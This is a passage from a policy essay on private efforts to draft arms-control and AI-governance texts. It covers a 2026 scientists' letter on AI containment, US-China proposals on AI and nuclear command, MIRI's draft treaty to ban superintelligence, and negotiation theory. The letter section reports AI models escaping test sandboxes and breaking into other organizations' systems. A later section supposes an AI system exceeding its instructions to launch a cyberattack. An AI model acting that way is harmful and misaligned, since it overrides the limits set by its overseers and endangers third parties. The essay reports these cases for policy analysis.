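Clarke reports that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the declaration "a useful starting point" and said its practical value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules. The organizers and participants also said their appeal needed urgent follow-up.

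### A letter about containment

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower and more specific proposal in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). Several organizations had disclosed that their AI models had escaped from sandboxes, closed computing environments for testing, and broken into other organizations' systems. The signatories recommend that anyone developing or testing a model capable of hacking keep it disconnected from the internet, at least at first. An international body would work out standards for models that need a connection. Organizations would have to report every containment failure to this body, and the reports would eventually become public.

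This resembles the Asilomar meeting of 1975 more than the 2026 principles do. Berg's colleagues also continued their research under containment matched to the expected danger, without first establishing how dangerous it was.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. The signatories' case for better containment holds even if he is right. They say the incidents can be read as evidence that models do not reliably behave as intended, or as careless security, and they want work on both.

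A few days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the EU's AI Act was sufficient for dealing with rogue AI. Even if it is, a European law alone will not ensure that a researcher in India learns what went wrong in a Californian laboratory. Toby Walsh, a signatory at the University of New South Wales, compared the proposed body to air-accident investigation, in which the whole industry learns from one crash. He added that countries could cooperate on reporting without all adopting the same regulations, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

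The signatories left governments to decide, among other things, which models count as capable of hacking, what counts as a containment failure, and who can make an unwilling company report one. A single government could make the body useless. Until two days before the letter appeared, the Trump administration had been blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. In September, Canada's AI minister had discussed a separate proposal with his G7 counterparts for a council to assess models. Neither body existed when the letter came out.

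### Who signs, and how often

Some of the same people wrote or signed several of these texts, so a diplomat who adds up the signatures will count some people two or three times and may overestimate how much consensus is growing. Bengio helped to found IDAIS and signed both the Global Call and the October letter. Transformer noted that many signatories of the Global Call, including senior Chinese scientists, had already signed an earlier statement of red lines.

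The organizers of the Global Call reply that they reached well beyond AI scientists, to economists, human rights advocates and former heads of government. They did, and this may have made the text vaguer, because a former president and a computer scientist can agree more easily that there should be red lines than on where to put them. The October letter also has hundreds of signatories, but they come mostly from related fields and could agree on a specific technical precaution.

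Gardels defends the opposite approach, arguing that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can counterbalance the companies and governments racing to build it. The Venice text, which a small group wrote, is more precise. But it is hard to call a former president of Baidu disinterested, and a group of Chinese and Western scientists leaves out most of the world's countries. Gardels also co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting.

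### Brookings, Tsinghua and the statement of November 2024

The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Tsinghua policy institute have convened a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The dialogue helps inform official discussions, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue had been running for five years by then, but the only documented link is that its members built on the presidents' principle in 2026. The idea could also have come from elsewhere. The signatories of the Berlin statement had wanted to keep nuclear weapons off autonomous robots in 2010, and the two governments had held official talks on AI in May 2024, so their own diplomats could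 have raised it. Showing that the dialogue was responsible for the 2024 principle would take a document like Khrushchev's letter on the black boxes, in which he named the scientists who had given him the idea.

The sentence was a political statement that defined no terms and provided no way to check compliance. In 2025, Gizmodo asked whether an agreement made under President Biden still applied under President Trump.

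In September 2026 two participants in the dialogue published more specific proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. If an AI system exceeded its instructions and started such an attack, the target country might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered it.

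Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should neither decide on nuclear use nor attack nuclear command systems on its own. He wanted the two countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The United States and the Soviet Union had used the sixth of their Agreed Principles of 1961 to justify different positions.

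Jiang also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents, which one side could use to say that an operation was accidental or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has doubts about the existing military crisis hotline. Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023, and she says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. A new hotline would help with an attack at machine speed only if officials had permission to answer it immediately.

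Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared. But the timing was good because, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start a new official dialogue on AI. Xiao is deputy director of the institute that convenes the Chinese side. The Center for International Security and Strategy has suggested that the official talks begin with the misuse of AI, and that the two countries consider a voluntary list of unacceptable AI activities in cyberspace.

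### What a treaty on nuclear launch would have to define

Most of these groups have their own version of the rule that humans should control nuclear weapons.

| Text | Rule |
|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Global Call, as an example | No AI receives launch authority or makes critical command-and-control decisions |
| Asilomar principles | AI must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause" nuclear use |
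| Rome Declaration | No automated system makes the final decision to launch |
| Jiang, September 2026 | AI neither decides on nuclear use nor attacks nuclear command systems by itself |

These rules differ more than they seem to. Suppose an AI system that analyses satellite data wrongly reports forty incoming missiles, and a president with eight minutes to act orders a launch. The Rome rule permits this because she made the final decision, but the Asilomar rule arguably forbids it because the system helped to cause the launch.

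A treaty would have to settle at least these questions:

- Which systems does it cover? "Automated" could include warning computers from the Cold War, while "AI" needs a definition that will still work after the next software update.
- Which decisions does it cover? Besides the launch order, it might include choosing targets, raising the alert level or issuing the warning itself.
- Which humans must decide? A treaty would have to say whether an officer may decide if a president delegated the authority to him years earlier.
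- How much control is meaningful? Berke and colleagues want people to be able to review and override AI outputs even under severe time pressure, and they recognize that people tend to trust machines too much. A treaty might need to require a minimum time for review, or a second source of warning that uses no AI.
- Does the rule still apply after launch? Somebody would have to decide whether a nuclear-armed drone or torpedo may change course or target by itself.
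- Does it cover attacks on the other side's command systems, as Sisson and Jiang would like?
- How does a government prove that a new system is safe? Berke and colleagues would allow new command systems only when somebody has shown that they reduce the risk of nuclear use. But no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so the evidence would have to come from exercises and simulations.
- Who checks? Berke and colleagues want civilian and military authorities to audit the data and logic of these systems, which presumably means each country's own authorities.

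Verification would probably be the hardest part to agree on. In 1961 the Soviet government feared that inspections of its remaining missiles would reveal where they were. Inspectors who could read a country's launch software might learn how to stop its missiles from launching, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow that. The Rome participants asked for something easier, "fail-safe reviews" in which nuclear states look for ways that AI could manipulate or take control of their forces. A government can carry out such a review without admitting foreign inspectors, but its rivals would have to take its word for the result.

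## Draft AI treaties and citizens' campaigns for one

Most of the expert groups that drew up red lines for AI left governments to set the numerical limits. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed some in a fifteen-article draft treaty. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the researchers define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

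In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) asked what rival governments should agree to if they thought there was even a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Two of their colleagues had just published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would do so. Scher and colleagues did not expect anyone to sign soon, because they thought neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development, but they wanted a text ready in case that changed.

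### The fifteen articles

Article I forbids countries to build or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone on their territory work towards it. Inspectors cannot enforce this ban on its own, because nobody knows how to recognize a superintelligence before it exists. The other articles therefore restrict the computing power, chips and new research that a developer would need to build one.

The drafters measure computing power in FLOP, which are single arithmetical operations such as multiplying two numbers. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of them, and the total is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives three limits:

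- Above 10²² FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros), a developer must report its code, data and estimated total, and wait for approval. Inspectors can pause the training if they dislike what they find.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may do "post-training", which means training a finished model further.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model at all.

Companies already train models well above these limits. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. Even among models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 took four times the top limit and gpt-oss-120B took five times. People could go on using these models, but nobody could train another on the same scale. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think guessing too high would be far worse than guessing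 too low.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored building. Inspectors would watch chip factories, and sales of advanced chips would need their approval. This looks feasible because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

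Chips already in use are harder to control. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to find them through sales records, electricity use, informers and short-notice inspections. They reject the easier option of monitoring only new chips, because the danger comes from the number of hidden chips, even if they are a small share of the total. McCloy made the same argument in 1961 about the missiles each side kept.

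Inspectors in the monitored buildings would then have to work out what the chips are doing. The same chip can train a new model or run an old one to answer questions, and the treaty restricts only training. The drafters hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually tell the two apart, but at first inspectors would have to be there in person. If they could not verify what a building's chips were doing, the building would have to close.

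Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research that would make cheating easier. Scientists could still work on medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The drafters think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also cite a centre that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work after the Cold War.

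A new technical body would run all this under an Executive Council. The Council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and other countries might never join. The body's director could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

### What sixteen chips could do

The largest cluster that a laboratory could run without inspectors would have 16 H100s. Its speed determines how long it would take to reach each limit. Nvidia rates an H100 at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. If the chips average half that rate, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the cluster would perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would be about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit arithmetic.

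| Limit | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: report and wait for approval | 14 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP: no post-training | 145 days | 72 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: no training | 4 years | 2 years |

A well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of this size. It could pass the reporting limit in two weeks without being inspected, so the treaty would rely on honesty and informers to enforce that limit. The ban at 10²⁴ is safer because training would take four years and the model would be out of date by the end, so few cheats would attempt it.

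A cheat could also pool chips with partners. A hundred laboratories with 16 chips each would need about two weeks to reach 10²⁴ operations if they could train one model together over the internet without losing speed. Slow connections make that impractical at present, and the draft restricts research on distributed training to keep it that way.

The bigger problem is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take a ninth as much in two years, and the 16 chips could train it in a little over five months. After four years it would take 1/81 as much, and the chips could train it in 18 days.

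The technical body could lower the limits to keep up, but it would have to shrink the permitted cluster too. After four years the largest unmonitored cluster would be a fifth of one H100, about as powerful as an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research in Article VIII, without which the limits on chips would stop working within a few years.

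They admit that progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. The treaty would fail if somebody invented a different kind of AI that needs few chips, which might happen. The drafters thought the treaty would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. Governments have not adopted it in the year since, and by the same estimate the delay has weakened its limits by a factor of three.

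### What comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

MIRI modelled Article I on the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It also took the regular review conferences from the NPT, among other treaties, but would hold them every three years instead of every five. The NPT left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the annotated version on the book's website, says governments would probably do the same with the AI thresholds. MIRI calls its numbers best guesses and kept them in the text to make the idea concrete.

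The drafters depart from the NPT most clearly in how they treat the countries that are ahead. The NPT let five nuclear powers keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and other countries have complained about the bargain ever since. MIRI's ban applies to everyone, including the two countries in charge of it. The United States would give up its lead in AI, which the drafters list among the ban's drawbacks.

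MIRI's draft treaty would also be harder to leave than the NPT, which a country can quit on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, kept its reactor and its plutonium, and tested a bomb in 2006. Under Article XV of MIRI's draft, a country must give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure that it cannot build superintelligence after it leaves. The clause would be useful if a government left because it had changed its mind about the treaty's burdens, but one leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate.

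The NPT contains no penalties, but Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty would let members respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions and visa bans and, if everything else fails, with cyberattacks or military strikes. Members would have to limit the harm, explain their actions publicly and stop when the project stopped.

Oddly, MIRI's draft requires the Council to approve short-notice inspections unanimously, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Baruch had tried to rule out such vetoes. MIRI's drafters give them to the two strongest members, which makes it easier for them to join, and rely on each country's spies to watch the other. This is probably realistic, but it means that the strict parts of the treaty would apply mainly to other countries.

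### Other drafts

The idea of capping computing power is older than MIRI's text. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty whose main provision was a global ban on developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computation. A milder proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would require developers above a compute threshold to have their models, security and management audited. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. A government that thinks most large models are safe could accept this version. But auditors would have to recognize a dangerous model in time, and MIRI's researchers do not believe anyone can reliably do that.

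More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a different method in October 2026. Two of them explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run existing ones. Inspectors would have less to work out, because the new chips would be of no practical use for training. Breaking the agreement would also take longer. MIRI's authors worry that a country with buildings full of ordinary AI chips could expel the inspectors and start training at once, but they accepted this risk so that people could keep using the chips. Under the October proposal, the old training chips would still need guarding.

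In November 2026, law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The next day, they proposed how to govern the technology in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security.

Whether restraint is rational depends on the size of the danger and on what each government expects the other to do. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 60 points, being the only one with superintelligence at 100, and losing the race at zero. Suppose also that any race carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000 points.

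If China holds back, the United States should too. It gets 60 by holding back, whereas building alone gives it a 90 per cent chance of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of minus 1,000, an average of minus 10.

But if China is already building, the United States faces the danger anyway. Its average payoff is minus 100 if it holds back. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, and a second project adds no further danger, its average is minus 55, so it should race.

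On these invented numbers, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries, but each would be foolish to hold back unless it could see the other doing so, which is a good argument for verification. The result depends on the assumed 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the chance is below about 4 per cent, building alone beats mutual restraint and each country has a reason to cheat.

### A ban on research

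Most people would find the research restrictions the hardest part of MIRI's draft to accept. Scher and colleagues say they dislike them too, calling such restrictions "normally a bad idea". But they see no alternative, because AI capabilities come from both chips and algorithms and would keep growing if a treaty limited only one.

In the United States the ban might also be unconstitutional. Under the First Amendment, which protects speech, courts very rarely allow a prior restraint, in which the government forbids a publication in advance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025), a legal study co-written by one of the treaty's authors, calls the classification of AI research a "classic" prior restraint. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers learned in training.

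MIRI's main precedent is a 1946 US law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have hardly tested this law. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere. AI research would be harder to keep secret because every company that trains a model wants to make training cheaper, while few people have a legitimate commercial reason to design a hydrogen bomb.

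### Force, and who controls it

MIRI says that Article XII would make war less likely. It argues that a government that really feared superintelligence might bomb a foreign data centre with or without a treaty, so it is better to give that government inspections, a dispute procedure and other things to try first. This is plausible for a country that has joined, but two governments cannot sign away the rights of a third that has not. MIRI cites Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter as a precedent for lawful force, but under Chapter VII the Security Council authorizes the force. A strike on a nuclear-armed state would also risk the kind of war that made Baruch's penalties hard to believe in.

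The authors want the ban to cover every country because partial restraint would gain little time. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Other countries may object to the Council. If a Brazilian institute wanted to train a medium-sized model on hospital records, Article IV would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve the training on the spot, and Brazil would have no vote in the Council that supervised them. The authors reply that a small Council can decide quickly and that these are the two countries whose participation matters, which is similar to what Brazil's diplomats have heard about the UN Security Council.

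Others fear that tracking chips and interviewing scientists would help authoritarian governments at home. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers. They reply that if a company built a superintelligence and could control it, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power with little public oversight, which would be much worse than intrusive inspections. But MIRI mainly argues that companies could not control a superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues are comparing the treaty with an outcome they consider unlikely. Their reply will mostly convince people who already think superintelligence is close.

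### Whether the danger justifies a halt

MIRI's summary calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Many researchers disagree. In a 2023 survey, people who publish at leading AI conferences estimated the chance of an extremely bad result if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Thirty-eight per cent put it at 10 per cent or more, and the rest presumably put it lower.

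The treaty's drafters try to persuade people who are less pessimistic than they are. They argue that no government would accept a 10 per cent chance of disaster from a nuclear power station, and that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and AI-designed germs. This is a sensible way to look for allies, but it makes a stronger case for some kind of pause than for the one they propose. They would like restrictions to last until researchers have spent years successfully solving safety problems, which might take decades. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects AI to cure diseases could reasonably prefer the five-year pause.

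Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is a more awkward opponent for them than a sceptic, because he has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 per cent, which is high enough for MIRI's argument. But on 30 November 2026 he wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He proposed laws to slow it down instead, including independent testers with the power to block a model, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor.

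MIRI responds to the first reason by noting that its treaty would bind China too. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher also argued that racing ahead of China leaves only a couple of months to make the technology safe. Amodei's slower pace would add some time. He and MIRI disagree more about whether anyone could enforce a halt than about how dangerous AI is. MIRI's draft at least shows in detail what enforcement would take. Amodei's company sells AI, so he has an interest in concluding that a halt is impossible, though he could still be right.

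Some defence analysts reject AI arms control altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the fact that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why governments are spending so much on it. MIRI agrees that AI could be that powerful but thinks no state would be able to control it.

### Petitions, protests and a bill in Congress

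Citizens' campaigns have published much shorter texts. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called on AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies did not pause. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it was safe and "strong public buy-in".

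Like Forsberg's freeze, the 2025 statement makes a single demand that people can understand without technical knowledge. But nobody could photograph a breach of a ban on superintelligence the way a satellite could photograph a new missile silo. Scher and colleagues present their draft as showing what such a ban could look like in practice. The campaign therefore had a detailed text to point to within weeks, which the freeze campaign never had.

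Other efforts include the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the 1946 plan, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. Protesters gathered under the slogan "Stop The AI Race" in November. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay published in Persuasion in the summer of 2026, argues that governments have concentrated on cyberweapons and missed the larger danger. It also describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to switch both off. If that account is right, a government can restrict a model quickly when it wants to.

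The official responses of autumn 2026 went in different directions and are hard to credit to any one campaign. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The bill is stricter than MIRI's draft treaty, which would let governments lift the ban once the technology was safe, but as an American law it would not bind a laboratory in Shanghai.

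Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any centralized international control of AI, according to The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Around the same time, twenty countries and the European Union called for AI to stay under human control, possibly with a global oversight body. The countries included Germany, Canada and South Africa, but not the United States, China or India.

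The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. These measures resemble the early steps MIRI has sketched towards its treaty. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure channels, tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. There is no evidence that either government got the idea from MIRI, and hotlines have been a standard measure since the Cuban missile crisis. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the September measures include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development, so they are not arms control.

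## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Since 1945, private drafters have had to choose between stating principles and writing a full treaty. Most scientists stopped at principles, but MIRI's researchers later wrote a full draft treaty on AI. The table shows what became of these texts and how many years passed between the first private text and a treaty on the same subject, whether or not governments used that text.

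| Case and first text | Drafters | Known funders | Form | Experts from rival states | Route to governments | Years to a treaty | States with the weapon or technology | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1945 | Franck's group, then five consultants | US government | Principles, then a detailed plan | No | Acheson, then Baruch | No treaty | – | An agency that inspects plants but does not own them |
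| Test-ban "black boxes", 1962 | Pugwash scientists | Not clear | Technical proposal | Yes | Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy | 34, and not in force | Some have ratified | A worldwide seismic network |
| Missile defence, 1964 | American scientists | Ford Foundation | An argument | Yes | Scientists with official contacts | 8 | Both joined | The argument, in the preamble |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980 | Randall Forsberg | Donors such as Harold Willens | One demand | No | Ballots and Congress | No treaty | – | A US halt to testing in 1992 |
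| Landmines, 1992 | A campaign, then Austrian diplomats | A veterans' foundation, in part | One demand and a draft treaty | Not clear | Canada, Austria and others | 5 | Many, but not the US, Russia, China or India | The complete ban |
| Arms trade, 1997 | Nobel laureates, then NGO lawyers | Not clear | Code, draft treaty, then principles | Not clear | Costa Rica and Britain | 16 | Britain, France and China, but not the US or Russia | Embargo and reporting rules, and a weaker rule on atrocities |
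| Nuclear ban, 1997 | Lawyers, scientists and physicians | Norway, for ICAN | Draft treaty, then one demand | Not clear | Costa Rica and Malaysia | 20 | None | The ban, without the timetable |
| Autonomous weapons, 2010 | Academics, then a campaign | Not clear | Principles, then treaty elements | Not clear | Expert talks in Geneva | None yet | In the talks | The word "control" in the experts' text |
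| AI red lines, 2024 | IDAIS scientists | Packard Foundation | Principles | Yes | Public statements | None yet | – | Nothing traceable |
| AI and nuclear or biological weapons, 2026 | Asilomar secretariat | George C. Lee II | Principles | Not clear | Public statement | None yet | – | Nothing traceable |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | MIRI researchers | Not clear | Draft treaty | No | Publication | None yet | – | Nothing traceable |

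The form of the text explains little about which proposals became treaties. Forsberg's short Call did not lead to one, but governments also ignored the long timetable in the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, and the landmine campaigners, who did get a treaty, had both a slogan and a draft. Only the treaty on missile defence took effect and bound every state it was aimed at. American and Soviet scientists had discussed missile defence for years, but they had also discussed the black boxes, and Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on how to use them.

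Funding is the hardest column in the table to fill. According to CNS, which organized the Asilomar conference, Lee is a private donor who supported it. The table gives no evidence that the source of funding decided the outcome. The consultants of 1946 had government backing and still got no agreement.

### A formula before the details

The best-known argument for settling principles first comes from the political scientist I. William Zartman. In a 1983 talk, printed in Bendahmane and McDonald's *International Negotiation* (1984), he divided negotiation into three tasks. Negotiators diagnose what each side wants, find a formula that defines the problem in a way both can accept, and then use it to work out the details.

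His example was Abraham pleading with God for the city of Sodom. Abraham first won agreement that a righteous God would not destroy righteous men along with the wicked. He then bargained over how many righteous men it would take to save the city, and got the number down from 50 to 10. The psychologist Dean Pruitt gave a simpler reason for this order, which is that people cannot think or talk about everything at once.

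Zartman did not claim that the stages are neatly separate, since negotiators keep checking whether the formula fits while they work on the details. But his 1978 review of case studies, as Wagner (1991) reports in *Processes for Impasse Resolution*, found that most negotiations went from formula to details rather than by trading concessions until the two sides met in the middle.

But a formula in Zartman's sense goes beyond shared aims and usually sets out what each side gives and gets. Egypt and Israel exchanged territory for security, and in the Cuban missile crisis the Soviet Union removed its offensive weapons in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. The Agreed Principles of 1961 contained no such exchange. They did not specify how much inspection the Soviet Union would accept for how much American disarmament. Most of the AI texts also list things everybody must give up,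 so Zartman's theory supports them less than it seems to.

Zartman also pointed out that a formula can leave things out, as the Cuban one did when it left Fidel Castro in power. Whether this works seems to depend on whether the parties can carry out the rest without settling the missing item. They could in 1963, when the test ban left out underground explosions. In 1961 McCloy and Zorin left out the inspection of retained arms, but the American government would not disarm far without it.

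A principle can also come with a procedure for settling its details. The American and Soviet governments agreed in 1961 that disarmament must give nobody an advantage, but they couldn't find a first step that both considered equal. Wagner describes a method that the political scientist Terrence Hopmann later suggested for this problem. Each side divides up to 10,000 points among its own forces according to how much it values them. Every six months, the other side chooses 400 points' worth to eliminate. A country that overrates its tanks must underrate something else, and its rival can then eliminate a large amount of that for few points.

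American and Soviet researchers tried the method in a simulation, and both alliances ended up with working defences. Wagner doubted that governments would accept it. The method also requires both sides to agree beforehand on how many weapons each has, information that Zorin would not let inspectors collect.

### What vague wording can achieve

Diplomats sometimes choose unclear words on purpose, a practice often called constructive ambiguity. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gives several reasons. A government that is losing an argument can limit its loss with a vague phrase. When the two sides are evenly matched, vague wording lets both claim victory at home. Even an unclear text also gives them something to build on later, whereas waiting might have hardened their positions.

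The 1979 convention against taking hostages let states cooperate against hostage-takers, its main purpose, without settling whether they could use force in a rescue. Israel had raided Entebbe airport in Uganda three years earlier to free hostages, and developing countries feared that a treaty would justify more such raids. The negotiators wrote a convention that neither grants nor denies a right to use force in a rescue.

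Vagueness also makes a text easier to sign, although it may not attract the countries that matter most. In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call for control of frontier AI. Stubb would have liked a new UN institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left its form open so that doubts about the UN would not sink the initiative, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organizers also chose not to ask for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders supported the call, which left the technical thresholds to later negotiation. The United States and China had not signed.

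A meeting in Spain that February on military AI suggests that governments are less willing to endorse more specific wording. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed its 20 principles, according to InfoCom, whereas about 60, including the United States, had supported milder texts in 2023 and 2024. None of these texts was binding. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. But tension between the United States and its European allies also made countries reluctant to sign, so the wording does not explain the whole drop.

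Principles are also quick to write. McCloy and Zorin agreed on theirs in about three months. The landmine treaty was ready for signature 14 months after Canada's invitation, but its supporters had left out the governments that wanted to keep their mines. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

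A third common argument for principles, that they last longer than technical terms, holds mainly when the thing the terms measure changes fast. MIRI's limits on computing power become outdated as researchers find ways to train models with less of it, while "meaningful human control" can apply to weapons that nobody has invented yet. But the ABM Treaty, which specified how many missile sites each country could have, lasted thirty years. Missile sites changed slowly and were easy to count.

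The ABM Treaty also provides the best case for ambiguity. On 20 May 1971 Nixon and Brezhnev announced that they would negotiate limits on missile defences "together with" limits on offensive weapons. The American negotiators took this to mean they would discuss both at the same time. The Russian text used the weaker word *pri*, and the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, understood that the defence treaty would come first. *Eric Grynaviski's Constructive Illusions* (2014), the political scientist's short account of his book, argues that each government backed the announcement because it could read the phrase in its own way. Both leaders had now committed themselves in public and would have found it hard to back out. A year later they signed a treaty on missile defence and a five-year freeze on offensive weapons.

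Grynaviski goes further and says that the two governments would never have cooperated in the 1970s if they had understood each other. This is hard to test, and the misunderstanding was about the order of the talks, on which either side could give way without giving up a weapon. The treaty itself was fairly exact about what each country could build. The case is much stronger support for vague wording in an announcement that opens negotiations than in the final agreement.

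### When the disagreement comes back

The most discouraging case for principles is the proposed treaty to end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for the treaty by consensus in December 1993. The resolution said the treaty should be "effectively verifiable" and treat all countries alike, but did not say whether the treaty would cover material that countries already had.

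Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, spent more than a year trying to settle whether a fissile material treaty would cover past production. His negotiating mandate of March 1995 instead allowed any government to raise the question during the talks. Mian and von Hippel (2015), in *Policy and Technical Issues Facing a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, quote his report, which says that some delegations thought the mandate covered only future production and others thought it covered past production too.

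This mattered to Pakistan because India had about five tons of plutonium from its civilian programme that it could use in weapons. Mian and von Hippel assume that an average warhead needs 4 kilograms. Allowing for the poorer quality of India's material, five tons would be enough for about a thousand warheads, when India was thought to have no more than a hundred. A ban only on future production would have let India keep the plutonium and stopped Pakistan from catching up.

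Negotiators met for three weeks in August 1998 and did not resume in the following decade, according to UNIDIR's *Fissile Material Negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament* (2009). The vague mandate was only one cause. The conference needed consensus to adopt its yearly programme, and China would not proceed without talks on weapons in space, which the United States opposed. Many countries without nuclear weapons also wanted a timetable for disarmament. A clearer mandate might have failed even sooner, since Shannon had found no agreement on what it should contain.

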